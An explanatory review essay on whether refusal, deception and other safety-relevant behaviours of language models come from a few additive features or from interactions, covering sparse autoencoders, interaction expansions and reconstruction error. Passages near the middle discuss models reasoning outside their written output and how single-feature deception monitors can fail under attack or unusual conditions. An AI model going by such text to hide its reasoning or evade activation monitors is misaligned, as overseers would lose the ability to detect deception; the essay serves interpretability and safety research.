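# Do refusal, deception and other safety-relevant behaviours of language models come from a few separate features or from complex interactions among many?

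## The two hypotheses and the terms they use

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and developers usually train it further to follow instructions and to decline some of them. Interpretability research studies what happens inside the network between the prompt and the answer. One open question in the field is whether a behaviour that matters for safety, such as refusing a dangerous request or deceiving a user, comes from a few separate internal quantities or from many acting jointly.

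When a user asks how to build a bomb and a model declines, the network has computed quantities that track properties of the text, such as whether the request is harmful or has a fictional frame. Suppose that harmfulness alone raises a measure of the model's tendency to refuse by 4 points, and a fictional frame alone lowers it by 1. If the effects add, a harmful request inside a story should raise the measure by 3 points. If it raises it by only 0.5, the 2.5-point difference comes from the combination of the two properties, and researchers call it an interaction. An account without interactions is called an additive decomposition, in which the total is the sum of each property's separate contribution.

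### Inside a language model

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that can have thousands of entries in large models. A stack of layers (96 in GPT-3) then updates these vectors. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the vector at each token position as a "residual stream", a running sum of the original vector and everything the layers have added to it so far. The numbers at a given point in the network are called activations, and the space of all values they could take is the activation space.

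Each layer has attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention heads carry information between token positions. For each earlier position, a head multiplies a query vector from the current position by a key vector from the earlier one to get a score. It then rescales the scores to sum to one and copies information from the earlier positions in those proportions. The MLP works on one position at a time and consists of neurons. Each neuron computes a single number, its activation, as a nonlinear function of the residual stream. It then multiplies a fixed vector by that number and adds the result back to the stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score for every possible next token.

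Although this design relies heavily on addition, effects on behaviour need not add. Every later layer puts the sum through products and nonlinear functions, so a neuron with a threshold can stay at zero when only one of two contributions is present and activate when both are.

### Features as directions

A feature, in the sense used here, is a property of the text or of the model's state that the model represents internally, such as "this request is harmful". According to the linear representation hypothesis, each feature corresponds to a direction, a fixed vector in activation space, and how far the activity extends along it is a single number, the feature's strength. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, write the activity as a sum

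x = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where the f's are strengths and the d's are directions. They add a qualification that matters a good deal for what follows: the features themselves are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input. Only the step from features to activations is a sum.

Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a weak version of the hypothesis (some features are directions) from a strong one (all the features a network uses are directions). The weak version is well supported by studies that report directions for sentiment, truthfulness, refusal and the latitude of places. Several models provide counterexamples to the strong version by placing the days of the week around a circle, which no single direction can capture.

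Whether a feature appears linear can also depend on how the researcher defines it. Lee and colleagues describe a case in which researchers trained a small model on records of the board game Othello and tried to recover the board from its activations. They got 62–75% accuracy when they looked for black and white stones, and 99% when they looked for "my" stones and "your" stones. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity is well defined only for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset. Claims about additivity should also specify all four.

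Researchers use directions to read information from a model and to change its behaviour. A linear probe is a classifier that reads a property from a weighted sum of activations, usually after training on labelled examples. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. Steering adds a direction to the activations while the model runs, and ablation removes a direction, feature or component. Researchers then observe how the behaviour changes. These interventions give causal evidence, but *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* shows that an intervention can produce the expected change by activating a "dormant parallel pathway", a route that plays no part in the model's normal operation. So a direction that can switch on a behaviour is not necessarily the one that usually produces it. Mathematical results link reading a feature to steering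 it, but Lee and colleagues point out that these results cover only the model's last layer.

The superposition hypothesis explains how a network could represent more features than it has dimensions. A space with 4,000 dimensions has only 4,000 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model plausibly represents far more properties than that. Under this hypothesis, the network stores the extra features along almost perpendicular directions. The features then interfere with each other, because one active feature looks like slight activity in many others. The interference stays low as long as features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once.

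"Toy Models of Superposition", by Elhage and colleagues, showed that small networks can store more features than they have dimensions. The networks were trained to compress 20 features into 5 dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the five most important and dropped the rest. As the features became rarer, it began to store additional ones in directions that were not all perpendicular, but only if the output passed through a nonlinear function. Elhage and colleagues considered it very unclear how far the result carries over to real models.

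### How a sparse autoencoder works

If both hypotheses hold, the remaining job is to find the directions without knowing in advance what they stand for. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rewrite a model's activity as a sum of a few active features from a large learned dictionary. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. Their encoder computes a strength for every feature in the dictionary:

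fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here x is the model's activity, eᵢ is a learned set of weights, bᵢ is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The resulting list of strengths, nearly all of them zero, is the sparse code. The decoder then rebuilds the activity from it:

x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

with a constant c and one learned direction dᵢ per feature. The difference between x and x̂ is the reconstruction error. Training minimises its squared length plus a penalty on the strengths, and the penalty is what pushes most of them to zero.

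A toy autoencoder might have two dimensions and three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8). The same vectors serve as encoder weights, every offset is −0.5, and the constant is zero. For the activity x = (3, 1), the weighted sums are 3, 1 and −2.6. After the offset and the ReLU, the sparse code is (2.5, 0.5, 0). The decoder returns 2.5 × (1, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 1) = (2.5, 0.5), so the error is (0.5, 0.5). The error's squared length is 0.5, which is 5% of the activity's squared length of 10.

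Templeton and colleagues used dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Up to 35% of the variance could therefore be left unexplained by any feature in the dictionary. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, an essay from the safety organisation Apollo Research, warns that even the features an SAE does find may not be the ones the model uses in its computation. Because an SAE learns to reconstruct activations, its features may instead describe the statistics of those activations.

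The decoder adds features together by design, so finding a sum there is not a discovery about the model. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026) illustrate the problem in *PolySAE* with the word "Starbucks". A decoder that only adds can represent it as "star" plus "coffee", which looks the same as a text that mentions both, or it can give the brand its own dictionary entry and lose the connection to the parts. They added terms for pairs and triples of features to the decoder. Classifiers trained on the resulting features improved by about 8% on average, while reconstruction error stayed comparable. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the model combines its features by addition.

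Some recent work questions whether a learned dictionary is necessary. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE features. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata) argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for neurons with several unrelated functions, the observation that first motivated the idea. If this is right, researchers can study a network's own parts directly, but they would still have to ask whether the effects of those parts add.

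### The rival view

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, compare language models to the weather and the brain, which are complex systems with countless weak, nonlinear connections and overall behaviour that does not reduce to a list of parts. They doubt that terabytes of model weights can be compressed into an explanation that a person can hold in mind. If they could be, they argue, a much smaller model would probably have worked as well. Compression can keep the core features, but it loses the long tail of unusual cases, where the risks often arise.

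The essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, accepts the weak linear hypothesis but doubts the strong one. It argues that a network that plays legal chess moves need not contain a feature for the rule for how knights move. Its knowledge of the rule may be tacit, spread over many circuits and heuristics that together produce legal moves without representing the rule anywhere. If so, an accurate list of the network's features could still leave out the mechanism behind a behaviour.

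The strongest rival position is that refusal or deception depends on many features whose effects change with context, that the features a dictionary finds are partly by-products of the method, and that simple accounts fail on exactly the inputs that worry safety teams. The argument from model size seems the weakest, because a vast model can still implement a particular behaviour simply.

The argument from unusual cases is harder to dismiss, because a simple account can fit typical requests well and still fail on rare ones.

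Hendrycks and Hiscott, however, recommend representation engineering, which finds patterns across many neurons and amplifies or suppresses them, much as steering does. They do not reject the idea that features are directions. The two camps therefore disagree more about what follows if features are directions than about whether they are.

### Three claims that often run together

Three claims often appear together: features are directions, only a few features matter for a given behaviour, and their effects add. Each can be true while the other two are false.

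Features may be directions, only a few of them may matter to a behaviour, and their effects may add, but any one of these statements can be true when the other two are false. Suppose a model stores ten thousand features as directions, and its tendency to refuse depends on which pairs of them occur together. Then many features matter and their effects do not add. When a model works out which day comes three days after Monday, only two features matter, the starting day and the number of days. But the starting day may lie on a circle, and "three days" raises the score for Thursday only if the start is Monday, so the effects do not add. A third behaviour might sum tiny fixed contributions from thousands of properties, each stored in a curved form that no single direction captures. Its effects would add, but many features would matter and they would not be directions.

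Experiments show that a feature can be a fixed direction in a real model without having an additive effect. Hoang and Chatterjee (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same SAE feature in many contexts and recorded how the scores for the next token changed. Few features had a consistent, one-dimensional effect. For most, the effect of removal depended on the surrounding text.

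Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured how much of a model's response the sum of its features' separate effects fails to explain. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active SAE features in a layer, removed many subsets of them, and tested how well the sum predicted the model's response to removing subsets that were not used in the fit. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the sum left about 2% of the variation unexplained on the median prompt. When they steered Llama-3.1 8B with combinations of 16 published SAE features and recorded its response to 1,400 exam questions, the sum left 64% unexplained. Both experiments used a small number of features that are directions by construction, so knowing that features are few and are directions does not settle whether their effects add. The paper did not test refusal or deception,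 and its figures cannot be assumed to apply to those behaviours.

### Where interactions can appear

Researchers can look for interactions in how the input words produce the behaviour, in how the features in one layer produce it, and in how features produce later features. They may find strong interactions in one of these places and not in another, even within a single model. The word "kill" should push a model towards refusal in a question about killing a neighbour but hardly at all in one about killing a frozen computer program, so the words interact strongly. By a middle layer, the model may have combined this information into one feature for harmful requests, and refusal may then depend on that feature alone. In that case, the interaction occurs earlier, where the features for "kill" and "neighbour" jointly produce the feature for harm.

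The choice of layer also matters, because a study that measures close to the output will tend to find additive effects. Ma and colleagues prove that the effects of features at a layer would add exactly if everything after that layer were linear. In eight of their nine comparisons between early and late layers, the unexplained share was lower in the late layer. Random mixtures of the same features showed the same decline in eight of nine comparisons, which suggests that part of it reflects how little computation remains rather than the quality of the features.

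The question has practical consequences for safety work. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports a growing concern at Anthropic that more of its models' reasoning is happening without appearing in their written output, which makes monitors that inspect activations more urgent. The simplest such monitor tracks one feature, and the simplest safeguard suppresses one. Either is reliable only if little of the behaviour depends on the rest of the model. The feature's meaning also needs checking. Templeton and colleagues found features related to lying and deception, but caution that knowing about lies differs from lying.

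A monitor is not necessarily safe just because the feature it tracks leaves little of a behaviour unexplained. If a deception feature accounts for 90% of the variation in a behaviour across a set of test prompts, the remaining 10% may come from slight errors on every prompt, which a monitor can tolerate. It may also come from large errors on a few prompts, and those are enough for the monitor to fail when someone attacks it or when the model is under unusual conditions.

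## Theory: what the order of an interaction means

A researcher has to define a feature's separate effect before saying that the sum of these effects leaves 10% of a behaviour unexplained. Two definitions are standard for features that are either on or off. The first is the effect of switching the feature on while all the others are off, and the second is the feature's average effect over many inputs. Either approach can describe any function exactly, but the two can lead to opposite conclusions about how much of the function is interaction. Both also sort effects by order, which is the number of features involved, so a separate effect has order one and a pairwise interaction has order two.

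### Measuring from zero: the Möbius expansion

Let S be the set of features that are on and f(S) the output, for example a refusal score. With n features there are 2ⁿ possible sets, so f amounts to a table of 2ⁿ numbers. The Möbius expansion (game theorists call its terms Harsanyi dividends) rewrites every entry of the table as a sum:

f(S) = sum of I(T) over all subsets T of S

The term I(T) is what the features in T contribute as a group, beyond what the smaller groups among them contribute. An inversion formula recovers each term from the table, where |T| stands for the number of features in T:

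I(T) = sum of (−1)^(|T| − |S|) × f(S) over all subsets S of T

For two features, this becomes I(a, b) = f(a, b) − f(a) − f(b) + f(none). In the refusal example from the introduction, I(a, b) = 0.5 − 4 + 1 + 0 = −2.5.

Kang, Erginbas and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Understand*, computed these terms for a language model that rates film reviews. Each word in the review "Her acting never fails to impress" is a feature, which they turn off by masking the word. "Never" and "fails" each have a negative term, but the pair has a large positive one. The full review scores +0.98, and without "never" it scores −0.96.

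Every function has exactly one Möbius expansion. The output with every feature off determines the first term, the output with only one feature on then determines that feature's term, and so on up to the full set. A network whose features have separate effects has an expansion, and so does a network in which nothing happens until five features coincide, so the existence of an expansion is no evidence about a model. Finding out how a model's features interact requires measuring which terms are large.

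The AND of two features is 1 if both are on and 0 otherwise. It has a single term, I(a, b) = 1. The AND of five features also has a single term, of order five. The OR of two features is 1 if at least one is on. It equals a + b − ab, where the last term corrects for double counting when both are on.

Ablating features one at a time can miss features that combine through OR. Suppose a model refuses whenever it detects a dangerous topic or an abusive tone, and a prompt has both. Removing either feature alone has an effect of 0, because the other is enough to cause refusal. A researcher might conclude that neither matters, although removing both ends the refusal. Adding either feature alone to a harmless prompt would have an effect of 1.

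The starting point also affects how many terms an account needs. The AND of five features needs one term if all five start switched off. If they all start switched on and are removed, it needs 31 terms, because removing any one feature brings the output to zero and every larger group then needs a correction. A behaviour that looks simple under steering can therefore look complicated under ablation, even though the underlying function is the same.

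Importance scores for single features can hide these distinctions. The Shapley value, a popular score, divides each Möbius term equally among the features in it, as Kang and colleagues show. Each of the two features therefore gets ½ for AND, 1 − ½ = ½ for OR, and ½ for a plain average.

### Averaging over inputs: the Fourier expansion

A working model may never be in the state where every feature is off. The Fourier expansion needs no such starting point. Write xᵢ = +1 when feature i is on and xᵢ = −1 when it is off. As O'Donnell (2021) explains in a textbook on such functions, each of them equals exactly one sum of the form

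f = c + Σ cᵢxᵢ + Σ cᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ + …

with one coefficient for every set of features. If each feature is on half the time, independently of the rest, all the products average to zero and are uncorrelated with each other. The variance of f is then the sum of the squared coefficients, leaving out the constant c, and it splits cleanly by order. Statisticians use a more general version, the functional ANOVA (analysis of variance), for independent features with any distribution.

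The additive share is the fraction of the variance that belongs to the order-one terms. *Mean dimension of radial basis functions* (2023) relies on the fact that the constant and the order-one terms together form the additive function closest to f in mean square. This means that no other set of separate effects would explain more of the variance.

For the AND of two features, each on half the time, the best additive function is

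¼ + ½(a − ½) + ½(b − ½)

where a and b are 1 for on and 0 for off. It predicts −¼ when both are off, ¼ when one is on and ¾ when both are on. The true values are 0, 0 and 1, so it is wrong by ¼ every time. Its mean squared error is 1/16, and the variance of AND is 3/16. The sum therefore misses a third of the variance, and the additive share is 2/3.

The additive share falls quickly as the AND includes more features. With n features, all 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets of features account for equal amounts of variance, and only n of those sets contain a single feature. The additive share is therefore n/(2ⁿ − 1), which is 3/7 for three features, 5/31 (about 16%) for five and about 1% for ten. Yet each of these functions is a single Möbius term and can be stated in a sentence, so a low additive share does not mean that a behaviour is hard to describe.

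OR also has an additive share of 2/3. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019) show in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* that AND and OR contain the same interaction with opposite signs. That interaction is XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two features is on. XOR alone has an additive share of 0, because b is equally likely to be on or off, so knowing that a is on doesn't help predict the output.

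Lengerich and colleagues point out that, in a model with separate effects and interactions, amounts can move between the two without changing any prediction. The same function can therefore appear in several forms that seem to contradict each other. Their solution is to count as interaction only the variance that no smaller set of features can explain, which gives the ANOVA terms again.

The two expansions can give opposite results at order one. XOR equals a + b − 2ab, so its Möbius expansion has two order-one terms, but its additive share is 0. The majority of three features, which is 1 when at least two are on, equals ab + ac + bc − 2abc, so it has no order-one Möbius terms, but its additive share is 3/4. When a study reports a "first-order effect", readers need to know whether the effect was measured from zero or averaged.

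Majority is a threshold function, which adds up weighted features and outputs yes if the total is high enough. O'Donnell proves that if such a function outputs yes on half of all inputs, its additive share is at least 1/2. For majority, the share falls towards 2/π, or about 64%, as the number of features grows. AND is also a threshold function, since it outputs yes when the count of active features reaches n, but it rarely outputs yes, so the guarantee does not apply to it.

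O'Donnell also proves Chow's theorem, which states that the constant and the order-one coefficients are enough to identify a threshold function among all yes-or-no functions. The AND of five features is a threshold function, so the constant and the separate effects determine it completely, even though the separate effects account for only 16% of the variance. A mechanism that adds up evidence and then applies a cutoff can therefore have a small additive share, and such a mechanism is close to what people mean when they call a behaviour simple.

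### Mean dimension

The additive share does not distinguish a function with pairwise interactions from one with interactions among fifty features. Mean dimension, a measure that the statistician Art Owen introduced, does. It is the average order of a function's terms, weighted by variance:

mean dimension = Σ (order of the term × variance of the term) / total variance

An additive function has mean dimension 1, and a pure interaction among d features has mean dimension d. For the AND of two features, two thirds of the variance comes from the features individually (order one) and one third from their interaction (order two), so the mean dimension is 4/3. The table assumes that the features are independent and that each is on half the time.

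| Function | Möbius expansion | Additive share | Mean dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two | a + b | 1 | 1 |
| AND of two | ab | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| OR of two | a + b − ab | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| XOR of two | a + b − 2ab | 0 | 2 |
| Majority of three | ab + ac + bc − 2abc | 3/4 | 1.5 |
| AND of five | abcde | 5/31 | 2.58 |

Mean dimension is practical to estimate because it doesn't require computing all 2ⁿ terms. A researcher replaces one feature at a time with a fresh random value and records the squared change in the output. They then halve the average squared change for each feature, add up the results, and divide by the output's variance to get the mean dimension.

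Hoyt and Owen (2020), in *Efficient estimation of the ANOVA mean dimension*, estimated the mean dimension for a neural network that classifies 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. The network's scores for the ten digits had mean dimensions between 1.35 and 2.0. Since every interaction has at least order two, a mean dimension of 1.35 implies an additive share of at least 65%. A mean dimension of 2.0 sets no minimum for the additive share, but it implies that terms involving 100 or more pixels hold at most about 1% of the variance. These results apply to images whose pixels are drawn independently of each other, and such images rarely look like digits.

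A function can have a high mean dimension even when its additive share is also high. For a yes-or-no function that returns yes half the time, mean dimension equals the average number of features that could each flip the answer alone. This follows from an identity about total influence that *Improved Approximation of Linear Threshold Functions* (2009) restates. For a majority vote of 101 features, O'Donnell's estimate of total influence gives a mean dimension of about 8. The additive share is about 64%, so most of the variance has order one, but a long tail of high-order terms raises the average.

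### How the inputs change the answer

All the figures so far assume that features are on half the time. If two independent features are each on with probability p, the additive share of their AND is 2p/(1 + p). The function stays the same, but the share can be almost anything:

| Share of inputs on which each feature is on | AND | OR | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
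| 90% | 0.95 | 0.18 | 0.78 |

When both features are rare, they almost never occur together. A sum then describes OR well, because it is wrong only when both are on. AND is true only in those rare cases, so the features' separate effects explain little of it. When both features are common and AND is false, usually exactly one feature is missing, which a sum can capture.

This matters for sparse autoencoders, whose features are designed to be active rarely. In the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, fewer than one feature in 100,000 was active on a typical token. An AND of two independent features that rare would have an additive share close to zero on ordinary text, but 2/3 on a test set with equal numbers of prompts for each on/off combination. Two studies could therefore correctly report very different shares for the same model.

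A similar effect occurs with features that vary in strength. According to *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects* (2020), the product of two quantities is a pure interaction only if the two are uncorrelated and average zero. If two independent quantities both average 5 and have a standard deviation of 1, additive effects account for 50/51, or 98%, of the variance in their product.

Correlated features cause a deeper problem. If a and b always occur together, the AND of a and b is the same as a alone, so no amount of such data can reveal an interaction. Researchers can break the correlation by changing one feature at a time, but then they measure the model on combinations of features that never occur naturally. Hahn, Feinauer and Borgonovo (2022), in *The Mean Dimension of Neural Networks*, found that their estimate can no longer be interpreted as a mean dimension when features depend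 on each other. For image classifiers, they used principal component analysis to replace the pixels with uncorrelated combinations of pixels. As they acknowledge, this does not make the features strictly independent, and it measures interactions among these combinations instead of among pixels.

Studies of language models often create their inputs by masking parts of a text. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) keep a random subset of a prompt's words, with every subset equally likely, and hide the rest. Each word is then present half the time, and the clean split by interaction order applies. However, the resulting shares describe how a model responds to texts with about half of their words missing.

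### How the output scale changes the answer

Suppose the log-odds of refusal are −4 + 3a + 3b, where a and b are each 1 if a feature is present and 0 if it is absent. (Log-odds are the logarithm of the probability of refusing divided by the probability of not refusing.) The two features do not interact on this scale. In terms of probability, the model refuses 1.8% of the time with neither feature, 26.9% with one and 88.1% with both. Each feature alone adds 25.1 percentage points, so adding their effects would predict 52.0% with both. The remaining 36.1 points are an interaction that comes entirely from the change of scale.

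With both features on half the time, the additive share of these probabilities is still 92%. If the researcher records only whether refusal is more likely than not, the output is 0, 0, 0 and 1 for the four combinations, which is an AND with an additive share of 67%. The same model is therefore 100%, 92% or 67% additive depending on whether the researcher records log-odds, probabilities or decisions.

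Statisticians have long used this. *Sparse Interaction Additive Networks via Feature Interaction Detection and Sparse Selection* (Enouen and Liu, 2022) describes additive models with a "link function", which transforms the output before the separate effects are added up. For yes-or-no outcomes, the link is the log-odds. Butler and colleagues use a classifier's raw score in some tasks, and in others a measure of how unlikely the original answer is under the model.

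Whether to measure interactions in log-odds or probability depends on the question. Log-odds are a natural choice for questions about mechanism, since a language model computes scores and converts them to probabilities at the end. A safety team that wants to know how often a model will comply with dangerous requests needs probabilities, including any interactions that appear only on that scale.

Some interactions remain under any change of scale that keeps larger outputs larger. In XOR, turning a on raises the output when b is off and lowers it when b is on. No such change of scale can make these two effects equal, because one is positive and the other negative. Similarly, in the film review, "never" lowers the score by itself but raises it when the review says the acting fails to impress. An effect that changes sign is therefore better evidence of an interaction inside the model than one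 that only changes in size.

### How the dictionary changes the answer

The order of an effect also depends on which features the dictionary contains. If it has a feature c that is on exactly when a and b are both on, the AND of a and b is c, so its order is one. A separate entry for "Starbucks" is such a feature, and PolySAE's extra decoder terms serve the same purpose.

The choice of dictionary can have a large effect even without new conjunctions. *Mean Dimension of Ridge Functions* (Hoyt and Owen, 2019) studies functions that depend on many independent, normally distributed inputs only through a single weighted sum. In interpretability terms, such a function depends on one direction. If that direction is a feature, the mean dimension is 1. If the features are the original inputs, the mean dimension depends on how abruptly the function responds. It stays bounded however many inputs there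 are if the function's slope stays below a fixed limit, but it can grow in proportion to the square root of the number of inputs if the function jumps at a threshold.

Two researchers could also correctly measure different orders of interaction for refusal because they chose different features. If a model refused whenever its activity along one direction passed a sharp cutoff, a researcher who used that direction as a feature would find an effect of order one. A researcher who used individual neurons as features could find many high-order interactions in the same activity.

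### When is an interaction irreducible?

A large enough dictionary makes anything additive, which might seem to make the whole dispute empty. The Möbius expansion proves the additivity: if every combination of features T has its own entry with weight I(T), the output is a sum of separate contributions. For example, XOR becomes a + b − 2c, where c is the entry for "a and b".

The difficulty is the number of entries. With 30 features, there are 435 pairs, as Enouen and Liu note, and more than a billion combinations of all sizes. A dictionary of 1 million features would need about 500 billion more entries to cover every pair, and one of 34 million would need about 578 trillion. Adding the pairs would also remove the sparsity that makes the code useful to a human reader. If 300 features are active on a token, all 44,850 pairs of them are active too, so an explanation would have 45,150 active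 entries.

A defender of additive accounts can reply that a dictionary needs only the combinations that matter. An AND of ten features takes one extra entry, and the other thousand or so combinations can be left out. This reply is strong if behaviours have few large terms, as a theorem by Ren, Zhang and colleagues predicts under certain conditions and as some masking experiments suggest. But some functions need a very large number of terms. Suppose that 40 features form 20 pairs, and the output depends on whether the number of pairs with both members on is odd or even. The exact Möbius expansion of that function needs over a million terms. O'Donnell proves that a sum of Fourier products also needs at least 2²⁰ terms (just over a million), even if it only has to get the sign of the output right.

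A researcher can also make any behaviour order one by adding a feature for the behaviour itself. For example, refusal has order one by construction if the features include "the model is about to refuse". Even if the model does represent such a feature, the interactions may only have moved to earlier layers, as in the example of the word "kill". Adding such a feature by hand for each new behaviour does not explain the behaviour.

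These points suggest a workable definition. For fixed inputs, a fixed output scale and a limit on dictionary size, an interaction is irreducible relative to that limit if no general-purpose dictionary within it turns the interaction into effects of order one. "General-purpose" means that the same entries must also account for the model's other behaviours, which rules out entries custom-made for the behaviour being tested. An autoencoder trained only to reconstruct activity meets this condition because its training does not target refusal or deception.

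Under this definition, the large interactions that Ma and colleagues found when steering a Llama model are real relative to the 16 features they used. Adding a feature for every pair would mean 120 new features, and adding one for every combination of two or more would mean 65,519. An additive account of the behaviour would still be attractive if a few dozen of these were enough, but it would be true but useless if it took tens of thousands.

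One suitable dictionary is enough to show that an interaction is reducible, but showing that it is irreducible requires ruling out every dictionary within the size limit, and an experiment can try only a few. A study that finds large interactions among the features of one sparse autoencoder therefore shows only that this dictionary lacks the right entries. A better dictionary of the same size might have them.

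## Reconstruction studies: how much of a model's activity sparse dictionaries recover

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers can't check a dictionary against the right answers. They usually check how closely the dictionary's sum matches the model's activity, and they have two standard measures for this. The first is explained variance:

explained variance = 1 − (mean squared length of the error) / (mean squared distance of the activity from its average)

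A dictionary that rebuilds every vector exactly scores 1, and one that returns the average vector every time scores 0.

The second measure is the rise in prediction loss. Researchers run the model, replace the activity at one layer with the reconstruction, and record how much worse the model becomes at predicting the next token. They often express this as the share of the loss "recovered", where 100% means the loss does not rise and 0% means it rises as much as when the activity is ablated. The ordinary SAEs that Koromilas and colleagues trained for comparison with PolySAE recovered between 97% and 99%.

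Neither number measures how much of a model's behaviour a dictionary recovers. Explained variance weights each direction by how much the activity varies along it, but a model may depend heavily on a direction with little variation. If refusal ran along a direction that held 1% of the variance, a dictionary could miss refusal completely and still score 0.99. Conversely, *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) discusses a part of the residual stream that accounts for much of the stream's length but has little direct effect on which token comes next.

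Prediction loss is closer to behaviour, but it is an average over ordinary text, so it may barely change when a model loses a rare behaviour. Suppose a reconstruction destroyed a model's ability to refuse, and one token in 10,000 was the start of a refusal. If the loss on each of those tokens rose by 5, a very large error, the average would rise by only 0.0005.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

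In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tried to predict the SAE's error from a weighted sum of the original activations, using about 247,000 activations from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. They could predict about half of the error vector and over 90% of its length, which would not be possible if the error were random noise. Across dictionaries, the results ranged from 15% to 72% for the vector and from 70% to 95% for its squared length.

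The error's length may be predictable because the error contains features that the dictionary lacks. When these features are nearly perpendicular, their squared lengths add, so each one contributes separately to the squared length of the error. The error vector is also predictable, which suggests that SAEs consistently fail on whole regions of activation space. Shrinkage can't fully explain this predictability. Engels and colleagues found that SAEs return vectors about 10% too short, which alone would produce an error perfectly predictable from the activity, but the predicted error pointed in a substantially different direction from the activity.

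Engels and colleagues call the predictable part of the error linear error and the rest nonlinear error. In the middle layers, larger dictionaries with the same number of active features reduced the linear error but left the nonlinear error roughly constant. The researchers use "absent features" for the part of the error that still larger dictionaries would remove. They extrapolated the trend and predicted that even very large dictionaries would leave some linear error and all of the nonlinear error. In some other layers, however, nonlinear error shrank slightly as dictionaries grew.

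To measure how much each kind of error affects prediction, they added one part of the error at a time back to the reconstruction in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. Each part restored the lost prediction quality roughly in proportion to its size, though linear error may have restored slightly more. They could not test absent features separately, because they had only estimated that category from the scaling trend. But the result means that nonlinear error affects the model's predictions and that a bigger dictionary probably won't get rid of it. The error may also contain part of what produces a particular behaviour, and that part would remain even if every feature in the dictionary were removed.

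Nonlinear error is the part of the reconstruction error that no weighted sum of the activations predicts. It does not by itself show that features interact to produce a behaviour, because an encoder with a threshold can create it even if the model only adds features together. Engels and colleagues tested the encoder's contribution by keeping the decoder fixed and using a better search for the feature strengths. The unexplained variance fell by 3–5%, but the nonlinear part barely changed, so a weak encoder is not the main cause.

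They suspect that nonlinear error contains relatively few ordinary features that the SAE hasn't yet learned. When they trained new SAEs on each kind of error, the one for nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for linear error, and its features were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. These fairly small differences fit the idea that the two kinds of error have different origins, but they don't establish what nonlinear error consists of.

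*Towards More Interpretable AI With Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, 2025) later froze the SAE and trained the surrounding model to work with its reconstructions, which removed 30–55% of the gap in prediction loss. Since the dictionary had not changed, a sizeable part of the original gap must have come from a mismatch between the reconstructions and the layers that take them as input. Even the loss measure therefore depends on the surrounding model as well as the dictionary.

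### A good reconstruction can use the wrong features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, got around the lack of an answer key by making artificial activity. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each vector as a sum of about 20 of them. The data therefore satisfied the additive hypothesis exactly. They then trained four kinds of SAE, each with 3,200 dictionary entries and a target of 20 active features, and counted a true feature as recovered if some entry pointed in nearly the same direction. (The criterion was a cosine similarity above 0.8. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

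In the easiest version, every feature was active equally often. Three of the four SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 features; BatchTopK, for example, found 3. The fourth, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the features. A TopK autoencoder keeps a fixed number of the largest strengths on every token, whereas BatchTopK selects across a batch of tokens, so the number can vary between tokens. Korznikov and colleagues think that TopK's stricter rule leaves less room for alternative solutions.

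The second version was more like real text, with some features active on one vector in 16 and others on only one in 300,000. All four SAEs explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three 7–9%, nearly all of them common. This is worrying for safety work because a feature for something like deliberate deception is probably rare in the ordinary text on which researchers train SAEs.

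For real models, Korznikov and colleagues compared normal SAEs with ones they restricted during training. One type had random decoder directions that stayed fixed, and another had a fixed random encoder. In a third type, with a "soft-frozen" decoder, each decoder direction could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

On Gemma 2 2B, the soft-frozen version explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for normal training, and scored 0.88 on an automated interpretability test, compared with 0.90. It did as well as normal training on a causal test, which swaps features between cities such as "Paris" and "Tokyo" and checks that the model's answer about the country changes while its answers about other facts stay the same. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* presents these results as a criticism of the usual metrics, and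 explicitly not as a verdict against SAEs.

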